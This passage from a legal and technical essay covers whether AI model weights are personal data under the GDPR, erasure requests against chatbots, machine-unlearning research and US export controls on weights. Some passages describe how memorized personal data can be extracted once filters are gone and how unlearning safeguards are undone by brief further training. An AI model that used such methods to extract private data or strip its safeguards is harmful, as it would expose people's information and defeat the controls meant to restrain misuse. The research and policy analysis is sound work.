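The Court had already considered the reverse situation in a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers. A manufacturer that has no record of a vehicle's owner may be unable to identify anyone from the number. If the manufacturer makes the number available to someone who can identify the owner, it is personal data for that recipient and, indirectly, for the manufacturer. This reasoning is important for developers who publish weights.

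National courts and authorities have mostly dealt with questions other than what a model contains. In May 2025, for example, the higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on its adult users' public posts. The case was about whether Meta could use the data for training, and the judges did not have to decide what the resulting weights contained.

### One model, offered in two ways

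Imagine a company whose model has memorized one woman's phone number from a web page. The number takes up twelve tokens. If someone enters the words that precede it on the page, the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.95. The chance that it produces the whole number is

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

At first the company offers the model only through an API. A filter blocks phone numbers and misses one in 10,000, so the chance of getting the number on any one attempt is 0.54 × 0.0001, or about one in 18,500. If the company closes an account after 100 suspicious requests, the attacker has roughly a 0.5 percent chance of getting the number first. The company has also deleted its training data, and only a few engineers can open the weights, under rules that forbid them to look for people.

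An authority applying the EDPB's test might accept that this model is anonymous, because the Board allows a different result for a model with restricted access than for one that outsiders can examine freely. A stricter authority might disagree, because an engineer who broke the rules would obtain the number within a few attempts, and the assessment must also consider direct access to the weights and the possibility that they leak.

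A year later the company publishes the weights. Anyone can now run the model without the filter or the limit on requests, and three attempts have a probability of 1 − 0.46³, or about 90 percent, of producing the number. The attacker still has to know the right words to start with, but many more people can now look for them. It would be very difficult to call the likelihood of extracting the number insignificant. Although the weights have not changed, the company is now distributing personal data and needs a legal ground for doing so.

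The Hamburg authority would give the same answer before and after the company publishes the weights, because in its view the file never relates to the woman. In California, the company could argue that its filtered service was not capable of outputting her number, but that argument fails once users can run the model without the filter. Under the Court's reasoning about vehicle numbers, the weights are personal data for people who download them and can identify her, and indirectly for the company that published them.

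A European business that downloads the model would have to examine its origins under the Board's opinion. A hobbyist probably would not, because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities. The company can take the file down, but other people now have copies, so this will not restore the restricted access that might have made the model anonymous.

### The proposal to redefine personal data

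In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change to Article 4(1) that could have reversed the outcome of this example. IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus* describes it as one of the most consequential changes in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Under the proposal, information would be personal data for an organization only if that organization could identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. The information would not become personal for that organization "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" had such means, according to IAPP's *EDPB, EDPS detail concerns over personal data definition in joint opinion*.

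A developer that could not identify anyone in its own model might then have published the weights for people who could, while claiming that the weights were not personal data in its hands. It would still have had to show that it could not identify anyone, which would be difficult for a company that kept its training data and much easier for a business that had only received the model and was passing it on.

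Defenders of the proposal, including in the National Law Review article, argued that it put the Court's established approach into the statute. That reasonably describes the part about each organization's own means, but the sentence about later recipients is harder to reconcile with the ruling on vehicle numbers. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected in February 2026 that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not".

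By the end of that month, the member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, had dropped the new definition from their draft. The Council's later draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), instead added a provision on passing pseudonymized data to a third party who can identify the people in it. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticized this retreat after arguing that the authorities had turned the GDPR into a "law of everything".

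The Council agreed its final position on October 21, 2026, and kept the existing definition, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. The two can begin negotiating only after that, so the 2016 definition still applies in December 2026.

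Another part of the Council's text may matter more for AI developers. The privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), says that a new Article 88bis would make it automatically lawful to process personal data "in the context of AI", because the law would presume that the company's legitimate interest prevails. Rudl describes a more modest change, in which companies could rely on legitimate interests for training and people would keep their right to object. If noyb's reading is right, it would matter less whether weights are personal data, because a developer could concede that they are and rely on the legal ground the statute provides.

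### Stopping a dangerous model on data protection grounds

If weights contain personal data and the developer has broken the GDPR, the EDPB says an authority can impose a fine, temporarily limit processing or order the deletion of the unlawfully used data. If nothing less is enough, it can order the deletion of the dataset or the model itself. Unlike the FTC in its settlements, the authority has to consider whether a milder measure, such as retraining, would be enough. The EDPB's examples of what to weigh include the risk to the people whose data the developer used, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of personal data and the cost of complying, but none concerns what the model could do to anyone else.

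A model that can write working cyberattacks might therefore pass an investigation that a medical chatbot would fail for reciting patients' records. If Hamburg's view prevailed, authorities could still act against the training and the service, but not against the weights themselves.

Authorities can act quickly against a service. In March 2023 Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people, had no legal ground for using their data in training, gave out inaccurate information about them and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had added privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. The Garante did not require OpenAI to delete or retrain the model.

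The Garante took similar action against DeepSeek in January 2025. It asked the Chinese company what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Two days after asking, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model earlier that month, and people in Italy could still download them and run the model on their own computers without sending DeepSeek any data.

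## 2023 to 2026: erasure requests and attempts to make a model forget

The Garante ordered OpenAI and DeepSeek to stop processing the data of everyone in Italy. Most people who complain about a chatbot only want it to stop producing a false statement about them, or want the company to delete whatever it holds on them. The GDPR provides for both, but engineers are still looking for a reliable way to do either in the weights of a large model.

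### What Article 17 requires

Under Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), a person can have a company erase her data "without undue delay" on any of six grounds:

- the company no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them;
- she has withdrawn her consent, and the company has no other legal ground;
- she has objected to the processing, and the company has no overriding reason to continue (if she objects to direct marketing, it needs no weighing);
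- the company processed the data unlawfully;
- another law requires the company to erase them;
- the company collected them while offering an online service to a child.

Objection and unlawful processing matter most for AI training because developers who collect text from the web usually rely on legitimate interests rather than consent.

The right to erasure has five exceptions. A company can keep data that it needs for freedom of expression and information, for a legal duty or public task, for public health, or for legal claims. It can also keep data for archiving, research or statistics if erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it. A developer whose model answers questions about politicians would probably rely on freedom of expression.

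A company that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data that the person wants their copies erased. Which steps are reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. The publisher of an open-weight model may be able to do little more than post a public notice.

The GDPR does not define erasure. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) cites *Nowak* in a footnote, where the Court of Justice equated erasing exam scripts with destroying them. National authorities questioned 764 organizations for the report and found that some had anonymized data instead of deleting it, using techniques that did not work well. An organization that ignores the right to erasure risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

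### The complaints against OpenAI

In April 2024 noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure whose birthday ChatGPT had repeatedly gotten wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it had no way to do so. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. OpenAI also did not tell him what data about him it had processed or where the data came from.

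The case has moved slowly. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement in May 2024 and that OpenAI sent Schrems a further reply in June, which noyb thought incomplete. In September the authority decided that the case did not belong to Austria alone, and by January 2025 it was with a complaints unit of the Irish authority. Noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as pending in October 2026, two and a half years after noyb filed it.

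A second complaint concerned a much more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years. The story was invented, but ChatGPT had his hometown and number of sons right. In its complaint, noyb (2025) asked Norway's authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to be accurate about him. By then ChatGPT no longer repeated the story, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, and noyb attributed this to ChatGPT's new ability to search the web. The Irish authority has since taken over this case too, and noyb listed it as pending in November 2026.

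Deleting training data might not have helped either man. The false murder story about Holmen probably wasn't in any document, and a model that has never seen someone's date of birth can still produce one, because a date is likely to follow the words "was born on". If OpenAI had removed every page about Schrems and retrained the model, ChatGPT might have given wrong dates more often. Web search improved ChatGPT's answers about Holmen, which it can do without changing the weights.

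OpenAI warns users that answers may be inaccurate. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce considered such warnings useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted by Digitalakademie@bw (2024), a German public-sector training body.

One smaller case did end. A person complained to the Dutch authority in October 2023 after asking OpenAI for, among other things, a copy of all their personal data used in training. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI explained that its training data have no index of people, and that searching for a specific identifier such as an email address would not find everything about a person. It searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. It then promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.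 The complainant did not reply to the authority's last letter, so the authority treated the matter as resolved, and OpenAI did not have to change any weights already in use.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, partly for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, but a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Garante's decision as the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the period of ChatGPT's launch. PPC Land reports that the Irish authority had been the lead authority for OpenAI for nine months when the Garante issued the fine. None of these cases has produced a ruling on whether a developer must take a person's data out of a model.

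### Blocking, editing and retraining

A developer can respond to an erasure request by blocking outputs, editing the weights, or retraining the model. Blocking uses a filter outside the model to stop certain answers from reaching the user, and leaves the weights unchanged. Editing changes the existing weights, usually through a short round of further training. Retraining produces new weights from a dataset without the person's data.

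Blocking a name is easy, but it also affects everyone else who has that name. Willison's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* lists six names that made ChatGPT stop with an error message. Many belonged to people, including an Australian mayor, who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them, though it is unclear whether data protection requests played any part in the blocks. The same names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, so the block was in the consumer app and not in the model.

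Germany's data protection authorities do not generally accept filtering as erasure. In the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024), they reasoned that the data behind an answer may still be available to the model in a form that relates to a person. A filter can help protect that person, but erasure has to make it permanently impossible to restore the link to them. The authorities did name fine-tuning as a possible way to correct false information. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen* (2025) adds that a company must be able to intervene at any time to carry out a deletion. Hamburg's authority belongs to this group, yet two months after the 2024 guidance it concluded that a language model contains no personal data to erase.

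France's authority, the CNIL, is more flexible. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) calls retraining the most effective technique, because it removes or corrects the data "at the heart of the model". A developer can collect requests and retrain periodically, but the GDPR allows one month to respond, or three for complex cases. If retraining would take longer or be disproportionate, the CNIL accepts output filters as an answer to an erasure request, provided the developer shows that users cannot get around them. It describes filters as dealing with some of a model's effects "without deleting data from the model itself".

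Neither authority has generally accepted that editing a model's weights counts as erasure. The CNIL calls research on unlearning promising but does not list unlearning among the two main techniques available today. It also warns developers that once the methods improve, they may have to meet requests they can refuse now.

Many of these cases depend on proportionality. The CNIL gives the example of a public figure who asks a developer to remove her from a large language model that accurately describes the office she holds. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer can in principle refuse. But the developer must in principle offer a solution to a customer whose insurance settlement appears in the answers of a model for insurers.

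The person making the request may first have to show that the model has memorized something about her. Developers often cannot determine this themselves, so the CNIL lets them ask her for prompts that reveal her data. The CNIL suggests testing the model with text she knows, such as an article about her with the end missing. Developers do not have to keep their training data just to answer such requests. This spares people the risk of a company storing their data indefinitely, but a developer that has deleted the dataset can no longer remove her data from it and retrain the model.

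The French compromise works best for a model behind an API because, as the CNIL notes, the most robust filters are part of the system around the model, not the model itself. A developer that retrains its model can contractually require business customers to use the latest version, but it has no such contract with people who download the model anonymously.

### When a model has forgotten something

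Researchers judge unlearning by comparison with retraining. Suppose a developer has trained a model on data D and now has to forget a part of it, F. The ideal result is a model that the same training procedure could have produced from everything except F. Training involves chance, so two runs on identical data give different weights. For this reason, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, compare probabilities instead of individual models. In the usual form of the definition, an unlearning procedure U succeeds if, for every set S of possible models,

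Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ S] + δ

and the same is true with the two probabilities exchanged. A is the training procedure, D∖F is the data without F, and ε and δ are small numbers that set how much difference is tolerable. If both are zero, nobody can distinguish unlearning from retraining by any test, and the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome is more than about 10.5 percent likelier under one procedure than under the other.

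The definition fits Article 17 fairly well, because it puts the company in the position it would have been in without the person's data. But *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that training on different datasets can lead to the same weights. The finished file therefore cannot prove that a developer removed someone's data, and a regulator would have to check how the developer produced the file.

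Full retraining meets the definition but takes a great deal of computation for a large model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, introduced a faster exact method. The developer divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers, for example by a vote. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The developer also trains each model in stages, adding part of its shard at each stage and saving a copy, so retraining can start from the last copy made before the record was added. On a dataset of shopping records, this was 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch. On a harder image task, it was 1.36 times as fast, with a small loss of accuracy.

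These savings shrink as requests accumulate. If there are n shards and k people ask for erasure, each with data in one random shard, the expected share of shards to retrain is

1 − (1 − 1/n)^k

With 20 shards, one request affects 5 percent of the system, but 60 requests handled together affect about 95 percent. A person whose details appear on many web pages may have data in every shard. Sharding also suits large language models poorly because the part trained on each shard would learn from only a fraction of the text, so it would be weaker.

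### Approximate unlearning and how well it works

Approximate methods start from the finished model and change it, without a guarantee that the result resembles a retrained one. The simplest runs training in reverse on the text to forget. The developer adjusts the weights to minimize

L(keep) − λ · L(forget)

where L(keep) is the loss on text the model should still know, L(forget) is the loss on text it should lose, and λ sets the balance between them. Minimizing the whole expression raises the second loss while holding the first one down.

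Reversed training can go too far, because the loss has no upper limit. A model that has memorized a phone number might give each correct digit a probability of 0.95, for a loss of about 0.05. A model that had never seen the number would give each digit a probability of about 0.1, for a loss of 2.3. Reversed training may push the probability down to one in a million, for a loss of 13.8. An outsider who noticed that one number was so improbable could infer that someone had asked the developer to remove it. The CNIL similarly worries that when a filter uses a list of names, odd gaps in the answers may reveal who is on the list.

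Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU*, a test of whether a model can be made to forget. They invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned language models on all 4,000 pairs. They then tried to make the models forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors. Since the authors did not exist, the researchers could also train a comparison model that had never encountered the forgotten ones, which showed what successful forgetting would look like. They measured how much probability each model gave to true answers relative to false ones, and used a statistical test to check whether the unlearned model differed from the comparison model. None of the four basic methods they tried unlearned effectively. Forgetting a real person is harder in one way, because their data are scattered through the original training text, not confined to 20 questions.

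A method for making a model forget can pass one test and fail another. In *MUSE* (2024), Shi, Lee and colleagues tested eight such methods on models with 7 billion weights that had learned either news articles or the Harry Potter books. They checked whether a model still recited the text, whether it could answer questions about the content, and whether an attacker could tell that the text had been in the training data. They also measured the model's general performance and how well each method handled large removals and repeated requests. Most methods reduced recitation and knowledge to some extent, but only one avoided serious leaks about what the training data had contained. The methods also damaged general performance and worked poorly for large removals. They had the same trouble with repeated requests, which a company that receives erasure requests every week would need to handle.

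*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied unlearning to dangerous knowledge. The benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, chosen as stand-ins for knowledge that would help someone cause serious harm. The paper's unlearning method, RMU, scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text while keeping its processing of ordinary text close to the original. In one model with 7 billion weights, accuracy fell from 63.7 to 31.2 percent on the biology questions and from 44.0 to 28.2 percent on cybersecurity, where guessing would give 25 percent. A general knowledge score fell only from 58.1 to 57.1. But the model also lost introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, which students and people who defend computer systems need.

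### Whether removed knowledge returns

A low score after unlearning can mean that the knowledge is gone or that it is still in the weights but no longer appears in the model's answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested for the difference. They had models unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and asked about the others. If the other facts had been removed from the weights, retraining should not have brought them back, but it restored 88 percent of the accuracy the models had on them before unlearning.

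Later work mostly supports this conclusion. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) showed in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that leading unlearning methods can be undone within 16 steps of further training, a tiny fraction of what it takes to train a model. Further training also undid the gentle edits in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026). These results matter less for a model behind an API, as long as the provider controls any further training.

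Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report a more durable method in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They first suppress the unwanted ability in a model, then train a fresh network on that model's outputs. The new network learns the old one's behavior but little of the suppressed knowledge, because the outputs no longer show it. In their tests, a model produced by one version of this method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and required 60 to 80 percent of the computing power. That is still too much for any developer of a leading model to use on each erasure request.

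### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that "unlearning" refers to two aims that need different methods and tests: removing the influence of particular training data from the weights, and stopping a model from producing certain content. Filtering a model's outputs does not change the weights, and a model can still make statements about a person after every document about him has been deleted. Even perfect control over outputs would not prevent misuse, since people can use a harmless answer as part of a harmful plan.

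If this is right, when a law orders "unlearning" without specifying whether the aim is to remove data from the model or to change its outputs, companies will do whichever is cheaper. Schrems and Holmen mainly needed better outputs, but a woman whose medical file a company used unlawfully may want the data removed even if the model never repeats them.

The German digital industry association BVDW (2025) argues, in effect, that the law needs only the second aim. It says a language model contains no editable records, so erasure inside it is impossible and people should exercise their rights against the outputs. It compares this to the Court of Justice's rulings on search engines, under which a person can have a search engine drop a link from the results for her name while the page itself stays online.

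The comparison is reasonable for a hosted chatbot, and the CNIL's acceptance of filters partly supports it. It is much weaker for open weights, because there is no equivalent of the search engine operator to receive the request. BVDW also maintains that nobody has shown a relevant real-world risk of extracting private details that appear only marginally in training data. That claim is hard to reconcile with the personal details that researchers extracted from GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

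### Erasing a person and removing a hazard

Developers use the same methods to remove personal data and dangerous knowledge from a model, but dangerous knowledge is easier to restore than a private fact. Once a private phone number has been fully removed from the weights, it cannot return unless someone supplies it, and an attacker who already has the number does not need the model. Knowledge of how viruses spread or how software fails is available in textbooks, papers and public code. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model on those sources, and a sufficiently capable model may infer some of the missing steps from the information that remains.

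Retraining without the data is therefore the right comparison when the aim is to remove a person's information. It is often the wrong one when the aim is to remove a dangerous ability, since a model that had never seen a set of dangerous papers might still have the ability they describe. Partial success is more useful against dangerous abilities, because a method that forces an attacker to spend weeks and a lot of money will stop many attackers, whereas a single leak of someone's home address may do all the harm she feared.

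Filtering the data before training has given the most durable results so far. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from a body of text, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what remained. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation used for training. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of material removed, outperforming existing safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

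The protection from filtering stays with the file after publication. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The models were also small, and a larger one might reconstruct more from the remaining text. Filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity, because much of the knowledge used to attack software is also used to write and repair it.

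Article 17 would not let an authority require any of this. The right belongs to people whose data a company holds, and it covers only those data. A developer could comply with every erasure request concerning a model that can write working cyberattacks, and the model would be just as dangerous. To make a developer filter hazardous material, an authority would need a separate power and would have to use it before training began, whereas erasure requests usually arrive after the model is finished.

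## January to May 2025: weights enter the United States export control list

Export controls can restrict a model because it is dangerous, whereas data protection authorities can act only if its developer has mishandled someone's personal data. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) restrict civilian items that could help a foreign army, a weapons program or a terrorist group. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the EAR, added the weights of the most advanced AI models to its list of controlled items. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the new entry.

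### Goods, software and technology

The EAR sort items into commodities, software and technology. Software is a collection of programs, and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute, or that someone can convert into a form it can execute. Technology is the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and it can take the form of a blueprint, a formula, a table or a conversation. A commodity is any article, material or supply that is neither software nor technology.

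The regulations further divide software into source code, which programmers write and read, and object code, which a compiler produces from source code for a machine to run. The distinction can affect whether an exporter needs a license. For example, the rule on deemed exports to foreign colleagues covers source code and technology but not object code.

Weights do not fit well into any of these classes. A hard drive is a commodity, but a developer can send the weights on it abroad without sending the drive. Weights are numbers that a separate program multiplies and adds. They contain no sequence of instructions and do nothing without that program. But the program is often short and public, and can run many models. Nearly everything that distinguishes a model that writes cyberattacks from one that writes recipes is in the weights, so it would be odd to call the short program software and the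 weights mere data.

If weights are software, they are more like object code than source code, because nobody wrote them and nobody can read them. But object code is compiled from source code, and producing weights from training data is only loosely similar. Compiling a program takes minutes and gives much the same result each time, whereas training a leading model takes months and gives different weights on every run.

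Technology fits better in one respect, since a table of numbers can be technology and nobody can use a model without its weights. But technology is normally information about some other item, such as a blueprint from which an engineer can learn to build a machine. Someone who obtains a model's weights learns very little about how to train a model, but already has most of the model itself.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, classified weights as technology. It created Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The same document describes AI models as "software programs", but this inconsistency had little practical effect because the new entry named weights directly and exporters did not have to work out which general definition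 weights met.

BIS could have treated weights as it treats encryption software. The EAR control that software "because of its functional capacity, and not because of any informational value", and treat it like a commodity for licensing. This reasoning would suit weights at least as well, since people want them for their function rather than for any information they could read in them.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

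The entry covered the "parameters" of AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, unless the weights had been published. It defined parameters as any values learned during training, including weights and biases (numbers that a network adds rather than multiplies by).

A common estimate is that training takes about six operations for each weight and each token. For Llama 3.1 70B, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

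6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

or about a sixteenth of the threshold. With the same amount of text, a model would need more than a trillion weights to reach 10²⁶.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the amount of computation used to train a model as a stand-in for the model's ability. Models trained with more computation generally perform better, and a developer knows the amount before training begins. BIS set the line at 10²⁶ operations because the weights of smaller models were already stored all over the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make it much easier to carry out activities that threaten national security. BIS acknowledged that better measures of ability might appear and said it would consider them.

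The threshold could also rise. The entry did not cover a model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If C is that number of operations, the effective threshold was

max(10²⁶, C)

BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model that was weaker than one they could download. But the comparison used an aggregate score, so a closed model that was unusually good at cyberattacks but ordinary overall could have escaped control if a downloadable model had a higher aggregate score.

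Exporters needed a license to send covered weights to any country. BIS would presume approval for 18 listed U.S. partners, such as Germany, Japan and Taiwan, and denial for everywhere else. An exception let companies based in the partner countries receive weights without a license in most of the world, if they met certain security requirements. BIS justified the strict rules by explaining that anyone can copy weights with basic equipment, and that a terrorist organization that obtained them might have the model's full abilities permanently.

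Fine-tuning counted toward the total number of operations. To protect people who adapt open models, BIS left out privately held versions of published weights as long as the extra training stayed within

max(2 × 10²⁵, 0.25 × C)

operations. A company that fine-tuned a published model on its own documents would almost never have come near this limit.

The rule also covered some weights trained outside the United States. The EAR already applied to certain foreign goods made in a plant that depends on American technology. BIS listed weights as technology, but it extended this approach to them by treating a data center as the plant, its advanced chips as major components of the plant, and the weights as its product. If a developer in another country used chips subject to the EAR to train a closed model above the threshold, the weights were subject to the EAR too. Later fine-tuning the model on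 other chips, or compressing it, did not change that.

BIS also warned American cloud companies that if they helped train such a model for the local subsidiary of a company based outside the listed countries, they should ask whether the customer planned to send the weights abroad. A cloud company that didn't ask might be helping to break the law.

Take an American developer whose closed model was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, outperforms every published model and can write working cyberattacks. Its choices would have had these results:

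| What the developer does | Result under the AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|
| Gives the weights to an American company in Texas | No export license needed |
| Sells API access to customers in Brazil | No new restriction |
| Sends the weights to a German company's data center in Brazil | No license needed if the company meets the security requirements |
| Sends the weights to a Brazilian company | License needed, with denial presumed |
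| Posts the weights online for everyone | No license needed |

The cyberattacks don't affect any of these results. The table would be the same if the model could only write recipes. If the developer had trained an equally dangerous model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, this rule would not have required a license to send the weights to the Brazilian company.

### Why publication ends control

The controls did not apply to published weights, so a developer that could not send its weights to a company in Brazil could still publish them for anyone to download. This follows from a general principle of the EAR that long predates the AI Diffusion Rule. Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.7 Published* gives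 examples such as public libraries, subscriptions open to anyone, unlimited distribution at a conference and posting on a public website. A note to ECCN 4E091 repeated the exclusion.

There are sensible reasons for the general principle. A license requirement cannot stop a foreign government from reading something in a public library, and scientists could hardly work if they needed permission to discuss published research with colleagues abroad.

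BIS gave additional reasons, specific to weights, for not controlling published models. Small research groups use open models to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies use them to build products that the large developers do not, including many of the best translation apps. Governments and independent researchers can examine an open model's risks for themselves. BIS also knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models less capable than the best closed ones. It concluded that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now".

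These are reasons to leave the open models of January 2025 uncontrolled, but the exclusion applied to any published model, however capable. BIS had justified its presumption of denial by the harm that a single diverted copy might do. Publication makes a copy available to everyone, including the terrorist organization in BIS's example, and nobody can recall it afterwards. Publication would also have raised C, which could have freed other developers' closed models from control.

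Many developers that have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model have a strong reason not to give it away, but Meta and several Chinese companies have published expensive models anyway. A company's commercial interests can also change faster than the EAR.

Another reply is that BIS could not have done much better. If it had restricted publication by American developers, users could have turned to foreign models, and much of the harm would have fallen on American researchers. This argument is persuasive when the foreign models are about as good, but not when an American model is far ahead of them, which is the case that mattered most to BIS.

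Publication does not always end control under the EAR. In August 2026, *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of the regulations, still had exceptions to the exclusion for published material in paragraphs (b) and (c). Paragraph (b) keeps encryption software under control after publication unless it meets certain conditions. Paragraph (c) covers files for making guns, if someone posts them online in a form ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Such a file is dangerous because a machine can use it directly, even if the person who downloads it knows nothing about gunsmithing. Weights are similar in this respect, so BIS could have used paragraph (c) as a model for an exception covering weights.

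The gap between open and closed models has since narrowed. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot planned to publish in full by July 27, 2026. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting a simulated intrusion into a corporate network, which took 32 steps to complete. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the intrusion once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times in ten.

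Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of 41 real weaknesses in a browser component. The best closed models did so on about 20. They ran with their safeguards switched off, so this compares raw ability, not what customers could get. The results support BIS's claim that open models were weaker, but they also show that an open model can now sometimes complete an attack on a weakly defended network from start to finish. Even without an American exception for published weights, a Chinese company could have released such a model, except perhaps to the extent that it had trained the model on chips subject to the EAR.

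### Source code in the encryption cases

A rule against publishing weights might also violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licenses to export encryption programs.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper and source code for Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised. The State Department told him that he needed a license. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled in his favor. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and that source code does not lose its protection because it can also control a computer.

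The court then held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a license on vague grounds of national security, the process had no firm deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The majority stressed that its holding was narrow. It did not hold that all software is speech, and it left open whether object code is protected.

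*Bernstein* is well known, but its authority is limited because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision later in 1999, when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the case ended without a new appellate ruling.

The decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but would need a license to export it electronically. The Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. It compared source code to a musical score, which musicians use to communicate even though most people cannot read it.

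Under the Sixth Circuit's ruling, the government can still restrict source code. Because code also performs functions, courts apply an intermediate test, which requires the government to show that the harm is real and that the restriction will directly and materially reduce it. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back so that a judge could apply this test to the relaxed rules.

### Whether weights are speech

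The best argument for extending these decisions to weights is that researchers use weights to communicate. Someone who publishes a claim about how a model memorizes text can also publish the weights so that others can test it. The experiments on Pythia that located memorized passages required public weights. If *Bernstein* protected source code because scientists need it to explain and check their work, a similar argument applies to some weights.

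However, the Ninth Circuit relied heavily on the fact that people write source code for other people to read. Programmers don't choose the values of individual weights, and a reader can't learn an idea by looking at one. At a thousand numbers a page, printing Llama 3.1 70B would take 70 million pages, and an expert would learn almost nothing from them, whereas a person could read Junger's chapter.

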